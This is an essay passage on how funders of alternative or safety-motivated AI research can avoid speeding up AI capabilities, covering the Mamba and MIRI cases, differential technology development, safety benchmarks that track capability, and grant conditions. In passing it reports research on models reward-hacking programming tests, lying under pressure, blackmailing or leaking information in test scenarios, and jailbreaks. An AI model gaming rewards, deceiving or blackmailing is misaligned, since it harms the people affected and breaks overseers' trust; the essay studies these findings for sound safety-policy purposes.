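Companies can copy a new architecture quickly. Two university researchers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, published Mamba with its code in December 2023. Less than four months later, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, which used Mamba layers. Mamba wasn't a safety project, but a safety motive wouldn't have made it harder to copy.

Because SPRIND asks competitors for tenfold improvements, its competition favours results that other developers will want to copy. One of the approaches SPRIND chose is meant to make large language models more efficient, which would directly help the existing paradigm.

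Tools can also spread by becoming training material. In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that frontier companies want hard new tasks to train their next models on. These companies could use ARIA's open-source proof toolkit to "advance formal reasoning capabilities".

He considered this a gain for both sides. A model can exploit an ordinary programming test by writing code that works only on the cases tested. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, 100 random tests will miss the fault 99% of the time, but a proof has to cover every input. Models trained this way would also be better at using ARIA's tools, which would make the tools more useful for checking AI's work. Making rewards harder to exploit is a good reason for this training, because exploiting rewards is among the failures that a new architecture is least likely to fix. But practice at long, exact reasoning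 could also make a model better at tasks unrelated to safety.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several founders of SPRIND's teams came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and researchers can also move from those teams to such companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who led CIFAR's neural network programme, joined Google in 2013. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who won the 2012 image-recognition contest with Hinton, later co-founded OpenAI.

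OpenAI is also the best-known case of a safety-minded project that joined the race to build more capable AI. In 2017, when it was still a non-profit, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, largely to gain some influence over its approach to safety. The grant probably did little to speed up OpenAI's work, since other donors had pledged up to $1 billion. But OpenAI's mission at the time of the grant did not guarantee what it would do later. SPRIND's competition is intended to produce companies that join the race. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the competition, said that Europe needs thirty companies able to raise billion-dollar rounds, and SPRIND will help its winners look for money on that scale.

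### MIRI's private search for an alternative

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, tried to develop an alternative without helping anyone else build powerful AI. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a search for foundations to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust the weights of nearly all neural networks. MIRI wanted these foundations to make AI transparent and easier to align from the start. It also announced that it would keep most results private and usually release one only if it expected a specific safety benefit.

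Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, used two pieces of mathematics to explain the worry that publishing research could speed up AI capabilities. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, to show how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and publishing a result like that would be harmless. Probability theory can't be used on its own to recognise cats in photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about whether an idea was safe to publish.

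MIRI expected this policy to have serious drawbacks. It would make recruitment harder, reduce feedback from outside scientists, and leave donors with less evidence of whether the work deserved support.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Donors were still interested, and Open Philanthropy alone gave MIRI $4.38 million that year.

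The case shows how secrecy can hurt a funder who wants several different hedges. If outsiders can't examine the work, they can't tell whether the theory was wrong, and another funder may fund the same mistake. The case doesn't show that secrecy prevents spillover, because a failed project may have had nothing worth copying.

### Getting safety to arrive first

A funder could instead judge projects by how they change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it, such as defences, safety technologies and less dangerous substitutes. It takes climate policy as an example to follow, because governments have brought forward low-emission energy.

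Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a reliable way to control it is six years away. If a grant sped up the control method by 18 months and dangerous AI by three months, the method would arrive three months before dangerous AI instead of a year after it. A grant that sped up both by a year would leave the gap unchanged, and governments would have a year less to prepare. In general, if a grant brings the control method forward by *a* months and dangerous AI forward by *b* months, the method's lead over dangerous AI grows by *a* − *b* months.

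A safer architecture reduces risk only if people use it in place of something more dangerous, just as a solar panel reduces emissions only if it replaces some coal power. If companies keep their transformers and add layers from the new architecture to them, the grant will mostly have advanced capabilities.

The test also requires people to foresee a technology's effects and control its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, though MIRI's difficulty suggests that foresight is hardest for basic research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research because safety is harder to measure. A general tool for AI researchers could therefore widen the gap between capabilities and safety even if researchers in both fields could use it.

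The Cooperative AI Foundation is one funder that states such a test. It supports skills that help AI systems cooperate, but wants them to advance faster than skills that also help with deception or threats. It cites understanding other agents as a skill that can serve either purpose. The foundation also says it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because others will pay for that.

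### Safety scores that measure capability

The test is harder to apply when the evidence for safety is really evidence of general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each model a capability score, using the single combination of test scores along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 70% of the variation. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety tests.

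| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −31% |
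| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability. GPQA was meant to help researchers learn to supervise AI that knows more than they do, but its scores track general capability, as scores on other hard exams do.

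A team applying for a grant might report that its new architecture repeats fewer misconceptions than a transformer does, when the architecture is simply more capable overall. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the reasons researchers present capability work as safety work.

But these correlations describe a group of models, so they can't show whether a particular project is worthwhile. A training method might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, even though the two usually rise together. Nor is a test useful just because its scores have a low correlation with capability. A funder would learn more by asking a team to compare its system's safety with that of an equally capable transformer.

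Later work supports separating safety from general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie under pressure and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general improvement.

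Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that how closely a safety test tracks general capability can depend on the scoring rule. They ran up to 22 models on four safety tests for agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether an agent's recorded actions were unsafe. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, an exam-style test, when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but at only 0.16 when only the safe records counted. By R-Judge's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

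In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail somebody or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (−0.44). The study was small, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test. They also warn about small samples, because an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, vanished when they compared 18 models.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds the correlation into a mathematical model. A voluntary body helps AI companies share resources, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. If it spends *s* a year and a share *ρ* of the work turns out to advance capability, then

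d*λ*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *ρ*)*s* and *μ* = *μ*₀ + *κρs*.

Here *λ* is the rate at which researchers learn to make AI safe, and *μ* is the rate at which the companies' AI grows in value. The constants *α* and *κ* set how strongly the spending affects each. If *ρ* is low enough, the fund eventually ends the situation in which companies race even though the risks outweigh the expected rewards, but if *ρ* is too high, a larger fund doesn't help. Kapelko treats a correlation between test scores as the share of a budget that leaks into capabilities, which is a weak step because a project can use a poor safety test and still do good safety work. But Kapelko sensibly puts finding projects that don't speed up the race ahead of raising money.

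### How much speed a grant adds

The main reply to these worries is that public grants are tiny compared with private spending. If AI companies spent $40 billion a year on research, a $60 million grant would add 0.15% to that. Even if the grant were repeated every year and progress rose in proportion to spending, a result five years away would arrive less than three days sooner.

That calculation works for routine research but not for a discovery that every company can copy. Suppose companies quadruple the computing power of their largest training runs each year. A method that made training ten times as efficient would then be equal to about 20 months of that growth. If a programme had a 2% chance of finding such a method, the expected speed-up would be about 12 days.

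The backup programme in the earlier example reduced the chance of harm by two percentage points. If each month of lost time raised that chance by 0.1 points, an expected loss of 12 days would add only 0.04 points, and the programme would still be well worth funding. But a programme that selected projects for their efficiency, and had a 50% chance of success, would add about one point, cancelling half of the benefit. Both increases would be smaller if a company would soon have found the method anyway. All these inputs are invented, but the example suggests that a funder should worry less about the size of a grant than about the criteria for selecting projects.

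One benefit of open publication is outside scrutiny. Researchers found that short passages could erase Mamba's memory, and they could test the attack because the models' weights were public. MIRI's private work never had that kind of scrutiny.

Some capabilities may also help defenders more than attackers. Dalrymple's verified firewall is an example, since an attacker gains little from a proof that somebody else's software is sound. The argument is weaker for the skills needed to produce the proof. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that AI that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Defenders benefit more only if they use the AI first and install the repairs.

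### Terms that limit the risk

A funder who still wants to support a risky project can attach conditions to the money.

| Condition | Main cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Slower science and less outside criticism | MIRI, for its own research |
| Staged release | Outside researchers wait for the full model | OpenAI, for GPT-2 |
| Payment after safety milestones | Tests take time, and a good team may run out of money | No published example known among funders of new architectures |
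| Payment after progress milestones | Little extra, but it may reward capability | SPRIND and the Foresight Institute |
| Written assessment of possible misuse | A little of the researchers' time | Proposed for alignment papers |
| Avoiding commercially valuable work | Excludes some useful alternatives | Cooperative AI Foundation |

Review before publication protects best against copying, but it also weakens a hedge the most, because a hedge needs outsiders to look for shared failures. American defence contracts can require approval before researchers publish, in order to protect military secrets. No funder of alternative AI seems to have published a similar rule to avoid speeding up AI.

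Staged release protects a method for a shorter time. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November while it watched for misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates published their own replica of that version in August. A delay of a few months can be useful if researchers use it to test the model, but it won't keep a method from competitors who know that it works.

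Payments in stages are already common. Foresight Institute may pay larger grants in parts, with later payments depending on progress, according to its *Request for Proposals* for research on the security of interacting AI agents. SPRIND describes its reviews between stages as progress reviews. Either funder could add a safety condition to its existing process. The hard part is choosing a condition that a team can't meet just by making its system more capable. A team could do that with about half of the tests that Ren and colleagues examined.

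*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of whether the method could help malicious users. The easiest condition for a funder to set would be to ask for the same assessment before making a grant, with an added question about whether the work could speed up AI capabilities. Researchers have a reason to play down the danger, so someone else would need to check their answers.

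A funder could also set different publication rules for different results. A team could immediately publish small models and records of their failures, which outside safety researchers need most, but wait to publish large efficiency gains until a reviewer had considered them. The small models would still reveal much of the architecture's design. The delay would also hurt a team that needed to impress investors, so SPRIND's winners would probably resist it more than a university group would.
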